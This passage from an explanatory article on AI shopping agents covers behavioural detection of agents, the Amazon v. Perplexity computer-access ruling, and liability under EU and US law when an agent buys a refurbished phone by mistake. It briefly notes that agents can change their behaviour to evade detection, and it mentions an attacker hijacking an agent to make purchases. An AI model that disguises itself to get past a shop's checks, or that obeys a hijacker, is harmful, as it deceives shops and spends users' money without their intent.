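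The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well this would work for a real shop. The program was tested on the same seven agents and the same site it was trained on. A fifth of the visits were used for testing, and only about 110 of those were by people. Even if it made no mistakes on those, the program could plausibly misidentify up to about 3% of human visitors, and a shop that blocked that many would lose a lot of customers. Agents can also change how they behave. When the researchers asked the agents to type with keystrokes, Claude switched to keystrokes, although it typed much faster than a person.

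Behavior is less useful than a signature as evidence in a dispute. It might support a claim that an agent rather than a person clicked "Place order", but it can't show whose instructions the agent was following.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A shop that recognizes an agent may want to block it. Amazon's suit over Perplexity's Comet browser is about whether US computer crime law helps Amazon do that.

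On 9 March 2026, a district judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without authorization after Amazon told it to stop. The judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained (Jones Day, 2026). The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold during the appeal.

To win under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon satisfied the district court about the loss but lost the appeal over who had "accessed" its computers. The claim under California's similar law failed for the same reason, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

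On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place despite Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The injunction is therefore gone, but the Ninth Circuit sent the suit back to the district court, where it continues.

The ruling is narrower than Rijo's summary, which says it leaves retailers with agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". Ropes & Gray note that the court was the first to decide the question and limited its answer to the facts presented, which involved an agent in the user's own browser. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and the ruling doesn't stop shops from blocking agents by technical means.

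The ruling may also affect arguments about responsibility. If an agent is a tool and the user is the one who accesses the shop, the user also looks more like the buyer. But the court was interpreting one word in an anti-hacking law, and it didn't decide who should bear the cost when an agent buys the wrong phone.

### Who answers for the wrong phone

The term that makes users responsible for auto browse's purchases is between Google and the user, so it doesn't remove any rights the user has against the shop or the bank. A court might also refuse to enforce a term that is unfair to consumers.

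In the EU, the buyer of the refurbished phone may not need to prove anything. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, someone who buys from a business online can usually cancel the purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, whether the agent, the shop or the buyer made the mistake. The buyer may have to pay for return postage. Hotel rooms and concert tickets for a particular date are exempt, so a mistake with those can be more expensive.

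US law has no such general right for online purchases, so the cause of the mistake matters more. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A buyer therefore can't void an order just because software placed it. The Act lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with a seller's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. It's unclear whether a misreading by the buyer's own AI agent counts as the individual's error. A checkout page that displays the order before payment would probably count as a chance to correct it.

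The bank may not help much either. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50, but use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In the example, the user gave the agent the task and approved the payment, so the charge looks authorized. The user would have a stronger argument if the agent had paid without asking, and a stronger one still if an attacker had hijacked the agent to buy something for themselves. Even then, the bank could argue that the user had given the agent access to the card.

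Card networks also have procedures for reversing a payment when goods don't arrive or don't match their description. Here the stored copy of shop B's page would weaken the buyer's claim, because it shows that the shop described the phone as renewed. If the page had described the phone as new, the stored copy would be the buyer's best evidence against the shop.

That leaves a claim against the agent's provider, whose software misread the page and left the phone's condition out of the approval request. The provider would cite its terms and the user's click on "Allow". The user could answer that the request omitted the one detail that mattered, and the audit record would show this. But the new phone at shop A cost only €130 more, so few people would go to court over that, and the shop's return policy will usually matter more than liability law.
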